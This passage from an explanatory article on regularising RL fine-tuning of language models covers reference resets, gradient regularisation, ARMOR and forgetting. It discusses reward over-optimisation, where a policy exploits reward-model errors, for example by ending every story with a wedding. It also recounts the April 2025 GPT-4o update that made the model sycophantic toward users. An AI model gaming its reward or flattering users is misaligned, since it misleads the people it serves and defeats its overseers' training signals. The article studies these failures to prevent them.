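In theory, resets only weaken the penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues found that they did more in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. For a Pythia model with one billion parameters, no fixed β matched the gold score that resets achieved. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the reference summary.

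| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued on this plateau, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's texts. The researchers think resets helped because the next round then began where the learned reward was more reliable. Resets did not help DPO consistently, possibly because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

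The gold standard used to measure these gains was another model, so people may not notice all of them. Resetting the reference model also weakens the protection that the original model provides. If a policy trained to write happy stories has begun to end most of them with a wedding, the next reference model will do so too, and the penalty will no longer discourage it.

### Gradient regularisation

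Ackermann and colleagues then encouraged small gradients directly, without a KL penalty or a reference model. If J is the average learned reward and φ stands for the policy's parameters, the new objective is

J(φ) − γ × ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the regularisation. A large gradient means that a slight change in the parameters would alter the reward a lot. The added term steers training towards flat regions, where the reward changes little.

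The argument for this assumes that similar texts deserve similar rewards. Suppose a reward model scores two nearly identical sentences 2 points apart, although their true rewards differ by at most 0.5. At least part of that gap must be an error. If a share P of the policy's pairs are like this, the theory implies that the reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect one by at least

2 × (σ(2) − σ(0.5))² × P ≈ 0.13 × P

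where σ converts a gap in scores into a predicted preference. A policy that avoids such sharp differences also avoids this source of error.

Computing the gradient of a squared gradient is expensive, so the code approximates it. It calculates the gradient g, moves the parameters a small distance ε along it, and calculates the gradient again:

( g(φ + εg) − g(φ) ) / ε

In a test on mathematics problems, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The added time was small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

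The researchers also tested the method on general instructions, using a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. They tuned the strength of each method separately.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
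| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reinforcement learning without regularisation improved the two smaller models little or not at all. The KL penalty helped at every model size, and gradient regularisation helped more. Gradient regularisation also did best in the mathematics experiment, where the larger model solved 75.7% of problems with the rule-based reward and 67.8% with the judge. But resets did slightly better with the most accurate of three reward models.

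The theory covers continuous actions, but language models choose among discrete tokens. The method may also fail when a reward model makes the same mistake across many similar texts. For example, if a reward model overrates every kind of wedding story, its error covers a broad, flat region, and the new objective would not steer the policy away from it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not encounter it. They did not test training for a single attribute, where the reward may not measure coherence.

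### Adding answers from an earlier model

Models can get worse even when every reward is correct. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, and its scores on the training problems kept rising while its accuracy on AIME 2024 began to fall. This is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation, the term they use, because the checker remained accurate.

One set of runs resumed training from the best checkpoint, used that checkpoint as the reference model, and varied the KL penalty weight, β. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell eventually. With β at 1, accuracy remained stable but stopped improving. When the original model was the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

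Stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(π, π_ref) but affected KL(π_ref, π) much less. The policy therefore still abandoned solutions that the reference model used. The ordinary penalty does little to prevent this because it averages only over the policy's own texts.

ARMOR puts such solutions back into the training data. For each problem, the reference model generates answers until one is correct, and the algorithm adds this "anchor" to the policy's own answers. Training then makes the anchor more likely whenever some of the other answers are wrong.

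The second part of ARMOR changes the probability ratio that PPO-style algorithms clip:

q = ( α × π + (1 − α) × π_ref ) / ( α × π_old + (1 − α) × π_ref )

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With a clipping range of ε, a token's probability can now rise to

(1 + ε) × π_old + ε × (1 − α)/α × π_ref

before further increases stop improving the objective. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% under the old policy and 10% under the reference model. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.7%, so the policy can recover a useful step more quickly.

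Anchors alone kept training stable but led to a lower peak, while changing the ratio alone raised the peak but did not prevent a later decline. Replacing the reference model every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed. The table compares the best checkpoint of ordinary training with the result of training that checkpoint further with ARMOR. QAE is another algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

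| Model and algorithm | Mathematics, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6%, 45.8% | 38.3%, 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1%, 44.8% | 40.8%, 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6%, 54.3% | 49.9%, 56.3% |

The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which are part of the mathematics average, but scores on the other two mathematics tests also rose. Applying the method to happy stories would be harder, because no program can confirm that an anchor is good. A person or a reward model could choose the anchors, but the reward model's mistakes would affect its choices.

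### Where a penalty still helps

A KL penalty can stabilise training on outdated answers, as it did for the number puzzle. Shah and colleagues saw the same effect when Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics from answers up to 10 updates old. They also cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference model closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

A penalty can stabilise training without tying the policy to its original behaviour. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no earlier language model to preserve. GRPO's error grew when rewards were rare, unless the objective penalised divergence from the version of the policy that generated the data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a more selective method, which ignores an answer with a negative advantage if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

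Another possible use of the penalty is to prevent forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new task doesn't exercise. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models trained on new tasks with reinforcement learning forgot less than models that reached similar performance through supervised training. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs.

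A larger KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting. InstructGPT became worse at some reading comprehension tests during RLHF, and raising the penalty coefficient β reduced the reward considerably without fully restoring the lost performance. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning worked better, probably because it trained the model directly on a wide range of text. A KL penalty measures drift only on the prompts used in training, so it can miss changes on other kinds of text.

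### Agreeableness in ChatGPT

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable shows how difficult it is to control an attribute in a deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on several rewards at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can be useful, since a thumbs-down often indicates a real problem, but users sometimes prefer agreement. The new reward helped outweigh the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

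As with the wedding stories, a KL penalty might not have prevented this, because chatbots already produce some flattery. Suppose the original model flattered users in 5% of its replies. A model that flattered them every time, but otherwise kept the original wording, would have a KL divergence from the original of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be only 0.06 points, so a modestly higher reward for agreement could outweigh it.

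OpenAI's account does not disclose whether the company used a KL penalty, which model served as the reference or how large β was. It also omits how far the updated model had moved from the reference and how the different rewards were weighted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a stronger penalty would have reduced the sycophancy or only slowed its growth.
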